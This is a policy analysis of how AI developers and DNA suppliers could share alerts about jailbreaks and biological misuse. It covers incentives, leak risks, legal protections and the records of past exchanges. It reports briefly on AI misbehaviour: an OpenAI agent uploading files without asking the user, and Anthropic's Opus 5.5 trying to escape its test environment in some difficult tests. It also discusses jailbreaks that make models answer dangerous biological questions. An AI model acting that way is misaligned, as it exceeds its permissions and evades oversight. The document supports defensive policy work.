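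In the two-company example, suppose an alert is still worth 3, but only 0.5 goes to the receiving company and 2.5 goes to the public. Two companies that both share then lose 0.5 each. Neither the prospect of future alerts nor the threat of exclusion would persuade them to share, because they would be better off without the arrangement. Sharing would depend on a subsidy, a legal duty or the companies' own sense of responsibility. This split in benefits is the strongest economic reason to expect less sharing about biological threats than about model copying.

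The evidence for these theories is thin. Laube and Böhme (2017), in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that many theoretical works assume sharing is beneficial, often without testing against real data. For AI, the high ranking of information sharing in *AI Security Priorities* is based on the judgement of just over 20 leaders and experts rather than on a measured effect.

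One of the few direct tests is a survey from late 2017, reported by Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues in *To share or not to share*. Of the 424 members of Switzerland's national ISAC, 262 responded. Members who expected help in return said they shared more, and those who found sharing laborious said they shared less. Hoping for a better reputation had no detectable link with sharing. These results fit the argument for repeated dealing, and suggest that a short reporting form might achieve more than public praise. But members who already shared a lot may have learned to expect help. The members also came from government and several industries, so many were not competitors.

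### When a leak harms the public

A leaked collection of working jailbreaks could help someone hurt people who have no connection with the company or its customers, whereas a leaked customer list mainly harms those two groups. This makes the exchange's own store of shared material a target. Gal-Or and Ghose list a break-in at the exchange among the costs of sharing, and describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT, a government-sponsored American centre for reporting security flaws. In one, a security company accused CERT of passing its confidential reports to third parties, and cut ties. In the other, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. These cases are old and one is only an accusation, so they show that such leaks can happen but not how often.

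Copying jailbreaks to more companies increases the danger from theft. Suppose six companies each hold 100 different jailbreaks and each has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year. If they don't share, thieves get an average of 6 jailbreaks a year. If every company holds all 600, a single theft exposes them all, and the average rises to about 35. An exchange can reduce this risk by giving members only the jailbreaks that work on their own models and deleting each one when they no longer need it for testing.

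A leaked list of biological warning signs, meaning the questions and orders that worry experts, could help attackers for years. Developers can fix most models after a jailbreak leaks, but they can't change the biology behind those warning signs. The exchange could give the full list only to a few biologists, who would review doubtful cases from members, or it could use the cryptographic methods described earlier.

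Companies that consider only their own losses may share too much as well as too little. A developer that has already fixed its model against a jailbreak loses little if the jailbreak leaks, even if it still works on other companies' models. The developer might send the jailbreak text to 120 companies to look cooperative, when a careful exchange would have sent it to ten.

### Three protections for one jailbreak

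Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that makes its newest model answer dangerous biological questions. The developer needs a week to fix the model, and five other companies would each need a week to fix theirs after hearing about the jailbreak.

The developer can send the jailbreak immediately on the condition that recipients use it only for safety work, as the Forum's agreement requires. This lets the other companies start responding as early as possible and discourages honest recipients from exploiting the alert commercially. But the restriction doesn't prevent theft, and sharing gives five more companies a working jailbreak that could be stolen.

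The developer could instead delay the alert until it had repaired its own model. Fewer people would know about the flaw while it was most dangerous to the developer, but the other five would stay exposed for two weeks instead of one. Delay is reasonable if the developer finds no sign in its logs that anyone has used the jailbreak. If attackers are already using it, delay mainly protects the developer. The developer would also be tempted to keep finding reasons to wait, so the exchange should set the deadline.

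The third option is to share a fix, such as a filter that blocks the jailbreak, but not the jailbreak. Recipients could install the filter in hours, and anyone who stole it would get something less useful than the jailbreak. But an engineer could test what the filter blocks and learn roughly how the attack works. The filter may also fail on a different model or block requests from honest biologists, and recipients couldn't easily check for either problem without the jailbreak.

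A rating could help recipients decide what to do before they see the jailbreak. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum has proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use. The system resembles the scores that security teams use for software flaws. In this case, the developer could send the rating and a filter on the first day, and give the jailbreak only to companies whose tests suggest their models are vulnerable. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, the developer should send it in full to all five immediately, with the use restriction.

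### Secrecy as an excuse

A company can use the same arguments to hide an embarrassing failure from customers and regulators. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the technology analyst Lian Jye Su called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that the process was still internal and voluntary. OpenAI therefore still decides which cases to disclose.

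Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which summarises a report by Axios, says that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not public. This is weak evidence of a cover-up, because most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm and developers run so many tests that even rare misbehaviour leads to many cases. In one set of deliberately difficult tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed environment 1.5% of the time, which would mean 3,000 attempts in 200,000 such tests. But outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished cases are trivial, still under investigation or embarrassing.

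One way to test a company's claim that it must keep facts secret is to ask what an attacker would gain from each one. The text of a working jailbreak would clearly help. An attacker would usually gain very little, at least after the flaw is repaired, from knowing when the company discovered it, how long it lasted, how many customers it affected and whether it has been repaired. A company that withholds those facts as well is probably protecting its reputation. Customers whose data leaked need to know that it leaked, even if they don't need to know how. A regulator may also need the technical details, under rules that keep them confidential.

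A company could also use an exchange to withhold information from a regulator. It might report a failure to the exchange, then tell the regulator that the exchange's confidentiality rules prevent it from saying more. Even if taking part creates no new reporting duties, as the Frontier Model Forum wants, the exchange's rules can state that sharing does not cancel any duty the company would otherwise have.

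Kolt and colleagues propose giving independent experts from universities and civil society much the same safety information as participating developers. Because these experts have no product to protect, they could tell a regulator whether withheld details were dangerous or merely embarrassing. But they could judge only the failures a company had recorded and shared.

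## What the law protects and forbids

Before a company sends an alert, its lawyers will ask who could sue over it, who else could get a copy, and whether any law forbids sending it. In the United States, the answers depend first on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act strongly protects warnings about attacks on computers, but it may not cover a warning about someone who wants help with a pathogen.

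### The 2015 Act

The Act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. The term covers more than data a recipient can match. It means information necessary to describe or identify any item on a statutory list. The items most relevant to AI are:

- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, or unusual activity that suggests one exists
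- suspicious probing of a system for technical information
- the harm an incident has caused, including a description of any stolen data
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits its disclosure

A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. Congress excluded actions that the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

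Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules, and exchanging the information does not break antitrust law. Nobody can obtain the shared information from the government through a Freedom of Information Act request, and regulators can't use it to take action against the lawful activities of the company that shared it. For most cyber threat indicators, the Act also overrides other laws that would forbid the disclosure, including privacy laws.

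A company that warns a competitor gets immunity from lawsuits. To get the same immunity when it warns the federal government, the company generally has to use a channel designated by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A developer that emails an FBI agent instead may keep the public-records protection but lose the immunity.

Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. Suppose a log contains an attacker's commands next to a customer's question about her medication. The company must delete the customer's name and question but may keep the attacker's email address. This duty is fairly weak, because it covers only information that the company knows to be personal when it shares. The Act doesn't require anyone to share a warning or to act on one.

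### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress set the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed for over six weeks, according to CNAS, before Congress restored them until 30 January 2026. They lapsed again for a few days, until a bill signed on 3 February extended them to 30 September 2026.

President Trump signed the next stopgap law on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). It extended the Act to 11 December 2026 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The Act was still in force in early December, but Congress appears not to have renewed it beyond 11 December. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but a Senate attempt to begin debate on the defence bill had failed in July.

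The Act continues to protect information that companies shared before it expired. If Congress let it lapse on 11 December, alerts sent after that date would have no protection. An exchange would need a rule for what its members do during a gap, such as sharing only techniques until Congress renewed the law.

### Three alerts under one definition

An alert about a stolen account easily fits the definition. If a hacker uses a customer's password to get into her account with an AI service, the access is unauthorised, so the developer can share the hacker's network address and describe how he got in. The developer would normally have to remove the customer's name and old conversations from the alert.

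An alert about a jailbreak is harder to classify, because its classification may depend on what the jailbreak makes the model do. If the model reveals another user's files, the jailbreak has defeated a security control in the ordinary sense. If the model only answers a biological question, the developer would have to argue that the model's safety filter is a security control and that bypassing it damages the system's integrity. An opponent could reply that every file is intact and the computer is working normally. The Act defines a security control as a protection for an information system and its information, which favours the opponent, but courts do not appear to have settled the point.

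Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, is more optimistic. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI. He still wants Congress to add distillation attacks. DHS guidance offers developers little help. CNAS found that the latest version, from November 2025, did not mention AI.

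The third alert concerns the man with the payment card, who opened his own accounts and used no jailbreak. He may have broken the developers' terms of service, but the Act excludes actions that only break such terms. His requests posed a threat to people but did not harm the developers' computers. This alert therefore probably falls outside the definition, along with a DNA supplier's alert about a suspicious order.

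The developer may still be allowed to send the alert, but without the Act's immunity, antitrust exemption or public-records protection, and it would have to comply with every privacy law that the Act would otherwise override. Oddly, the Act lets the government use a cyber threat indicator to prevent an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. If the man had hacked a laboratory to steal a pathogen's sequence, the laboratory's warning would qualify as a cyber threat indicator, and officials could use it to stop a biological attack.

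The defence bill would not clearly close this gap. MeriTalk reports that the bill would define AI, update the government's sharing procedures and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. S. 3741, the Senate bill on DNA screening, would exempt from disclosure only the information that suppliers submit under it.

### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

AI developers and DNA suppliers may also want to discuss threats with officials in private. From 2006 to March 2025, infrastructure companies did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires public notice and open meetings when a group regularly gives federal officials joint advice. CISA (2024) explains that DHS exempted CIPAC from that law, so its meetings could be closed.

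When DHS ended CIPAC, the 16 sector councils lost their legal means of giving the government formal advice in private. A company could still warn the FBI about an attacker, because meetings held only to brief officials had never needed CIPAC's exemption. Even so, Smart Cities Dive reports that some sectors had since stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with the government, according to industry representatives.

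DHS announced a replacement for CIPAC on 1 July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for sectors, industries, regions and cross-sector problems. The official notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts ANCHOR-CI from the advisory committee law because of the sensitive subject matter. CIPAC's meetings were also exempt, although CyberScoop presents the handling of this exemption as a key difference between the two.

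CIPAC probably did not protect its members from liability, although Smart Cities Dive and Health SystemCIO both report that ANCHOR-CI omits liability protections CIPAC had given them. DHS created CIPAC under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary exempt a committee from the advisory committee law but grants no immunity from private lawsuits. CISA's account of CIPAC describes closed meetings and possible exemptions from public-records requests, but no such immunity. Members may have been relying on other laws, including the 2015 Act. Their complaint about losing protection still matters, because executives who believe they have lost it will say less.

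The notice omits many of CIPAC's written rules. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists governance procedures, ethics requirements, meeting processes, membership lists and recordkeeping as missing, and says they are expected to appear later in bylaws. CISA will also have more control, because it must approve ANCHOR-CI's councils and members. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) described CIPAC's sector councils as "self-organized, self-run, and self-governed". Some participants have objected to ANCHOR-CI's two-year term, although section 871 sets that limit for all such committees and allows repeated renewals.

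A cross-sector council could give AI developers and DNA suppliers a private place to meet officials. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggests AI threats as a possible subject for such a council. The article also warns that the exemption doesn't shield records from the Freedom of Information Act. If a developer gave CISA a slide about the man with the payment card, a journalist could request it. CISA might withhold the slide under the Act's exemption for trade secrets or another of its exemptions, but the developer couldn't count on that. If a state official on a regional council also kept a copy, that state's records law would apply, and some state laws offer weaker protection.

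### What rivals may agree on

Suppose a hacker is using stolen accounts at two rival AI developers. One developer sends the other the hacker's network addresses, and the recipient searches its logs and closes three accounts. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption covers this exchange. But if the two developers also agree never to serve a certain customer, they may have organised a boycott. The Act expressly does not permit boycotts, price fixing or exchanges of customer lists. A developer that sent a rival a list of all 5,045 users flagged in the earlier example could have trouble showing that it was not a customer list.

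Ordinary antitrust law would probably govern an alert about the man with the payment card. It has long allowed rivals to warn one another about dishonest customers. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had shared information about contractors who used supply contracts for particular jobs to obtain cement they weren't entitled to, and had circulated lists of customers who were behind on their bills. The Supreme Court found this lawful, partly because each company decided for itself how to treat the customers.

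An agreement to refuse a customer is riskier, particularly if the companies that make it dominate the market and the customer has no other supplier. It may be illegal even if the companies mean to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because such bidding might endanger the public. A court could well treat an agreement to refuse a suspected biological attacker differently, since it would hardly raise prices, but few company lawyers would want to test this.

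The use restriction on the example alert protects both the sender and the customer, because it requires each supplier to decide about the order for itself. The Frontier Model Forum's shared guidance on dual-use prompts is also legally safer if members can depart from it. A binding promise to refuse the same questions would look more like an agreement to limit what all six companies sell.

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement saying that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They distinguished technical facts about threats from information about prices, output and business plans. The agencies appear never to have withdrawn the statement, but in December 2024 they withdrew the broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors that it cites. The statement explains how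 the agencies intended to enforce the law. It offers limited assurance about sharing information on biological misuse, because it was written with network security in mind and doesn't bind courts or stop a customer who is refused service from suing.

### Private conversations and personal data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store messages for the public may disclose. The restrictions depend on whether the information is a message's contents or a record about the account, and on whether the recipient is another company or the government.

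| | To another company | To the government |
|---|---|---|
| Account records, such as a card number | The provider may disclose them | The provider needs consent, legal process or an exception |
| Contents of messages | The provider needs consent or an exception, such as protecting its own service | The provider needs consent, legal process or an exception, such as an emergency |

Under these rules, a developer could share the man's card number more easily with a DNA supplier than with the FBI. But it couldn't readily share his conversations with the supplier. The exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property might cover a conversation that contains a jailbreak, but it fits poorly when the danger is to the public.

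The emergency exception lets a provider disclose contents to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A message from a user saying he has made a toxin and will release it tomorrow would meet this test, but a weak suspicion about someone who may be a microbiology student probably would not. The exception does not cover disclosure to DNA suppliers, so even in an emergency a developer might have to send the conversation to the police and let them contact the supplier.

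Congress wrote the law long before chatbots existed, and how it applies to them is unsettled. A developer could argue that it is the intended recipient of its users' prompts and may therefore consent to disclosing them. A user could reply that the company is storing and processing his data for him. Either way, a company that breaks its own privacy policy risks action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving customers. DNA suppliers are in a simpler position because they are the intended recipients of their customers' orders. They mainly have to comply with their contracts, privacy policies and state law.

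The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data whether or not the company holding it carries messages, and it applies to American companies that offer services to people in the European Union. A card number in protected form can still fall under the regulation. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for someone who can identify the individual but not for a recipient with no realistic means of doing so. The operator of a matching service might therefore escape some duties, but a developer that finds a match in its own customer file would not.

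A company needs a legal basis for sharing a customer's personal data, and an exchange would probably rely on "legitimate interests". The GDPR's examples of these include preventing fraud, protecting networks and reporting possible crimes to the authorities. The company must weigh its interest against the customer's. It could more easily justify giving the police a well-supported report about one person than sending a vague suspicion to five competitors. The regulation also restricts private companies' records of criminal offences, and lawyers may disagree about whether this restriction covers unproven suspicions.

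A company that receives personal data from somebody else must normally tell the person the data describes within a month. It can withhold the notice if doing so would seriously undermine the purpose for which it is using the data, as it might during an investigation. That reason would weaken once the hub withdraws the alert. An exchange operating in Europe would therefore need a way to tell innocent customers that they had been suspected, which the example alert lacks.

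### When an exchange acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government, but it doesn't apply to private companies unless they act as the government's agents. *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how it can apply to a private organisation. Software at the internet company AOL identified one of an email's four attachments as child sexual abuse material. Nobody at AOL opened any of the attachments before the company forwarded the email to the nonprofit centre that runs the CyberTipline. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments, including the three that AOL's software had not matched.

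A federal appeals court held that the centre was a governmental entity because federal law had given it special duties and powers in law enforcement. The court said that even if the centre was not a governmental entity, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst had opened more than AOL had examined, which was a search that would normally need a warrant. Courts later let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

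A voluntary exchange that companies run to protect their own services is much less like that centre. It would resemble the centre more if Congress required companies to report to it, gave it powers that others lack, or let officials choose what it searched for. An organisation running the split-order mechanism in S. 3741 under federal designation could therefore face the question, and a court might exclude evidence against a real attacker.

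To reduce this risk when conversations are shared through an exchange, the developer's own reviewer should read everything the company intends to send, and the hub's staff should open nothing further. If police want the rest, they can seek a warrant. Officials may send the exchange general warnings, but they should not ask it to search for a named person without legal process. It is less clear how much privacy courts would recognise in chatbot prompts. Courts have traditionally given account records less protection than messages.

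### Reporting duties and trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum fears that sharing could trigger a duty to report to regulators. The main AI laws require a report when certain events occur, so sending an alert does not create that duty. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

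None of the three example alerts would meet these definitions unless further harm occurred. However, a stolen account may fall under state laws that require companies to notify customers when thieves obtain their personal data.

Sharing can still affect when a company has to report, because it changes what the company knows. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has between two and 15 days to make its first report, depending on the harm. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If one Forum member tells another that the recipient's model helped attackers shut down a hospital network, the recipient may now have a deadline that it would not have had outside the exchange. Regulators could allow a short time to check whether an alert is true before the period begins. A general exemption for anything learned through an exchange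 would reward companies for routing bad news through it.

A company that shares may also worry about losing its trade secrets. Under US federal law, a trade secret must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that tells five rivals the threshold of its misuse detector can keep this protection if they first promise confidentiality, but will probably lose it if they don't. Under the 2015 Act, sharing a cyber threat indicator with the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection. Companies that share with one another need a contract to get the same result.

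Trade-secret law generally allows reverse engineering, so a developer that shares a filter should have recipients agree by contract not to use it to reverse-engineer the detector behind it. Even then, if somebody publishes the secret, the developer can sue whoever leaked it but can't make the information secret again.

### The case for a new safe harbour

The lack of legal protection for warnings about biological misuse is the best argument for a new safe harbour. A developer can warn a rival about a stolen password with immunity from lawsuits, but it has no comparable protection when it warns a DNA supplier about a possible biological attacker. If the warning is wrong, the customer might sue for defamation. American courts often excuse an honest warning to someone with a good reason to receive it, but the developer may have to go to court to find out whether that defence applies. The alert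 also creates a legal risk for the supplier, because if it ships the order anyway and somebody dies, the victims' lawyers will cite the alert as proof that it knew of the danger.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001) gives American banks a safe harbour to tell one another about customers they suspect of terrorist financing or money laundering. The banks must register with the Treasury, keep the information confidential and use it only for listed purposes, such as deciding whether to keep an account open. Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers and DNA suppliers, although banks know far more about their customers' identities than these companies do.

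There is little evidence about how much more information companies would share. One legislative staffer, quoted by CNAS, thought letting the 2015 Act expire might cut the flow of cyber threat information by 80 to 90%. Yet Daniel, a co-author of the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. Both can be true, because the Act was in force for most of that year. Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and most DNA suppliers and AI developers would be new to it.

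Industry groups wrote in a letter that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). But they were lobbying for an extension, and a software flaw fits the Act's definition much better than a suspicious customer does.

Immunity for sharing could end up protecting negligence. Suppose a developer ignores repeated warnings that its filter is broken, a user gets dangerous advice and people die. The developer then shares an alert about that user. If the law is badly drafted, the developer could argue that the alert and everything connected with it are beyond the reach of a court. A safe harbour should therefore protect the act of sharing but leave the developer liable for the broken filter. The 2015 Act broadly does this, since its immunity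 covers monitoring and sharing but doesn't excuse poor security.

The fear of surveillance is harder to answer. An alert about malware may reveal almost nothing about anyone's opinions, but people ask chatbots about their health, politics and research. Senator Rand Paul, who has blocked a long-term extension of the 2015 Act, wants it to include a ban on government pressure on companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters has accused him of confusing the Act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials and whose contacts with social media companies angered Paul. Even if Peters is right, Paul's concern applies to an exchange of alerts about users. An official who couldn't lawfully punish someone for asking about a virus might suggest that every AI company review that person's account.

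Congress could limit both dangers by making the safe harbour narrow. The law could protect a supplier that asks developers about an order it can't resolve, and a developer that warns suppliers about a severe and well-supported threat, but not the sharing of bulk lists of flagged users. To qualify for immunity, a company could have to remove unneeded personal data, state its confidence level and correct mistakes promptly. The law could also forbid the government from using an alert for anything except preventing or prosecuting the threat it describes. A company that knowingly sent a false alert should have no protection.

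Even a narrow safe harbour would remove innocent people's right to sue over an honest mistake. In the earlier example with overlapping detectors, about 25 of every 26 flagged people were innocent. If Congress takes away that right, it should give them something in return, such as the right to learn of the alert once secrecy is no longer necessary, to have it corrected everywhere it was sent, and to claim compensation from a fund that the members pay for.

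## Who runs the exchange, and how older exchanges have fared

An exchange can correct a false alert only if somebody knows where the alert went. In the hypothetical case, the hub's duty analyst knows this. A trusted third party also has to admit members, check alerts, match records, set use restrictions and investigate breaches. Software can do some of this work.

### What software can replace

| Task | What software can do | What people still have to decide |
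|---|---|---|
| Admitting members | Check a member's digital credentials at every login | Whether an applicant is a genuine company that can keep secrets |
| Checking alerts | Reject an alert with a missing field or an invalid signature | Whether the evidence supports the stated confidence |
| Matching | Nearly all of it, through private matching | Which identifiers to compare, and how many flags should open a record |
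| Setting use restrictions | Limit queries and block access after the expiry date | What a recipient may do to a customer |
| Investigating breaches | Record who opened which alert | Who broke the rules, and what the penalty should be |
| Correcting errors | Send a withdrawal to every recipient and chase those that don't reply | Whether the alert was wrong |

Matching is the only task for which cryptography could nearly replace the institution. Cryptography can't verify that a new DNA supplier is a real business, and a criminal who joined through a shell company could use private matching to find out whether anyone suspected him.

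Breaches also need a human investigator. The hub could word a sensitive alert slightly differently for each recipient, so that a leaked copy would show whose it was. Someone would still have to find out whether an employee sold that copy or a thief stole it.

One body doesn't have to do all six jobs. Private matching already needs two independent operators. Appeals should also go to people who didn't check the original alert, so that analysts don't judge their own mistakes.

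### Four possible operators

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving safety reports from developers needs information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. A private operator would need most of these too.

| Operator | Independence | Access to secrets | Funding | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association | Weak, because members control it | Good for company secrets, poor for classified ones | Members' fees | Mainly to its members |
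| Independent non-profit | Good if no company or funder dominates | Depends on contracts and security clearances | Grants and fees, which may be unstable | To its board, and to the public if it publishes audits |
| Government agency | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Good for classified secrets, but companies may hold back | Taxes | To legislators, courts and inspectors |
| Regulated utility | Fairly strong, if its regulator is | Whatever the law requires companies to provide | A compulsory levy | To a regulator and the courts |

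Members of an industry association such as the Frontier Model Forum can trust it with jailbreaks partly because they control it. For the same reason, a customer they had wrongly flagged could hardly expect the association to rule against its members.

An independent non-profit avoids this problem if no single company can dismiss its director or stop its funding. IBBIS, the Geneva non-profit that decides who may see Microsoft's data on weaknesses in DNA screening software, already does similar work on a small scale. The SAFE draft also calls for independent governance.

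A government agency can compare an alert with classified intelligence, and some agencies can arrest a suspect. Inspectors can examine an agency's files and publish their findings. But companies tend to tell regulators less, and an agency's priorities can change after an election.

A regulated utility would be a private monopoly, with a public regulator approving its budget and rules. The closest example is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a non-profit that sets and enforces reliability standards for the electricity industry under federal oversight. It also runs the industry's ISAC, which it funds through charges on the industry, and keeps the ISAC's staff separate from its enforcement staff. An equivalent for AI and DNA would need a new law, and companies required to join might share only the minimum.

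An independent non-profit looks like the best initial choice for alerts about people. It can start work without a new law, and it doesn't sell products or prosecute suspects, though funding is its main weakness.

### What happened to the Multi-State ISAC

The Multi-State ISAC, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, helps American state and local governments defend their computers. Federal money let it offer most of its services free for about two decades, and by 2025 it had about 18,000 members, including small towns and school districts.

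The government cut part of the funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the centre on 30 September. CISA said the agreement had reached its planned end and that it would support local governments directly. DHS had also barred states from spending its cybersecurity grants on the ISAC's services. The ISAC charged for membership from October.

The federal government had been providing about $27 million a year, or $1,500 per member. If only a quarter of the members had stayed and the budget had not changed, each would have had to pay an average of $6,000. A large state can afford that more easily than a rural school district, which may have no security staff and so needs the help more. A member that leaves also stops reporting the attacks it sees, so the remaining members lose information.

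The non-profit was legally independent, but one funder could change who had access to its services. An exchange for AI and biology could limit any single funder to a quarter of its budget and keep a year's costs in reserve. It could also set fees by revenue, so that a DNA supplier with ten employees would pay less than Google.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

Exchanges usually publish how much their members share. Fewer publish what recipients did with it, and almost none can show what harm they prevented.

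The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme has unusually good public records because the law requires regular inspections. CISA offers the service free. A participant's computer sends in an indicator, such as a hostile network address, and software checks it for personal data and refers doubtful cases to an analyst. CISA then hides the sender's identity and passes the indicator to the other participants' computers.

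A 2024 audit by the DHS inspector general found that participation in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the volume of indicators fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. One federal agency accounted for most of the lost volume, having stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving its data into AIS. CISA also paused recruiting participants in May 2022 without explaining why, and one organisation discovered the service only through its own research. CISA could not tell the auditors how much AIS cost.

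Volume then recovered to about 10.3 million indicators in 2024, up from 1.1 million the year before, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). But a single cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024, supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. That is about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, so the total probably counts many of them twice. Without that platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

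Meanwhile, the number of direct participants had fallen to 105. AIS cost an average of $1 million a month to operate, or about $114,000 a year per direct participant. The cost per user is lower, because ISACs and commercial products pass the indicators on to many other organisations.

Sharing more indicators did not make them more useful. Eight participating organisations interviewed for the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) generally said that most indicators came with too little context to act on. Some indicators flagged harmless items, and a participant that trusted one might block a legitimate website. CISA improved a list of known harmless items to filter these out, and later added a score based on whether other sources corroborated an indicator.

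For the 2025 audit, inspectors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only ten, all private organisations. Those interviewed considered AIS useful and effective. This is weak evidence, since organisations that found it useless had probably left or ignored the request. None of the three audits included a count of the attacks AIS had prevented.

The privacy record is reassuring but limited. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, 2025) found no known harm to anyone's privacy in 2023 and 2024, and no complaints that agencies had failed to remove personal data. But people can't complain about sharing they don't know about, and a hostile server's address is far less personal than a chatbot conversation.

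CISA's *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* accepts that security staff now value context and precision over volume and speed alone. MeriTalk's *GAO Adds Improving CISA Info Sharing to Priority Recs List* reports that Congress's auditors want CISA to assess whether its mix of centralised and federated sharing is the best one, and whether to retire some methods.

### Commercial feeds and a volunteer coalition

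Many companies also buy threat intelligence, and subscriptions from leading vendors cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two of these vendors. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track, they had on average only 2.5 to 4.0% of their indicators in common. When both listed an indicator, the second typically did so more than a month after the first.

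In a broader comparison covering several months of 2018, the second vendor had 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first had 1.3% of the second's. If each vendor had found its indicators independently from the same pool, these figures would also estimate how much of the pool each one covered. Together they would cover

1 − (0.870 × 0.987) = 14.1%

and miss about 86%. The true coverage may be higher, because vendors watch different customers' networks and would therefore find fewer of the same indicators than chance predicts.

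Small overlap supports the case for sharing, since each company has information that the others lack. But if two AI developers' lists of suspicious accounts overlap as little as these feeds do, private matching will rarely find anything, and an exchange that requires several flags before opening a record will leave most records closed.

In 2020, a volunteer group called the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition published a free list of malicious web domains that anyone could use. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) followed its work in *Helping hands*. The coalition attracted more than 4,000 members, but only 47 contributed indicators to its main sharing group, and ten of those 47 made 90% of the contributions.

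The coalition automatically listed a domain if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal, which combines results from security companies' tools, had flagged it as malicious. A domain with fewer than four flags counted as clean, and volunteers were supposed to review those in between. These thresholds kept false alarms low but rejected most new discoveries, because few scanners had flagged them yet. Only about 5% of members' contributions reached the list. Most entries came from security companies, and few related to the pandemic.

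Volunteers had little time for doubtful cases. A tool that let all members help became available in June, after activity had peaked. An exchange for biological misuse would need paid reviewers, especially for alerts that only one company could have sent.

The researchers also found that browser makers, domain registrars or other defenders had acted against 58.4% of the domains before the coalition listed them, and against 25.1% of those related to the pandemic. The coalition thus gave users earlier warning of many threats, particularly pandemic-related ones. The researchers did not measure how many people avoided fraud as a result.

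### Lantern and the terrorist-content database

Lantern, which shares signals about child sexual exploitation, is closer to an exchange between AI developers and DNA suppliers. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, announced it in November 2023 after a two-year pilot, and Meta supplied the technology. Members upload signals such as email addresses, usernames and keywords linked to abuse. A member that finds a match must investigate under its own policies, because the Tech Coalition does not treat a signal as proof.

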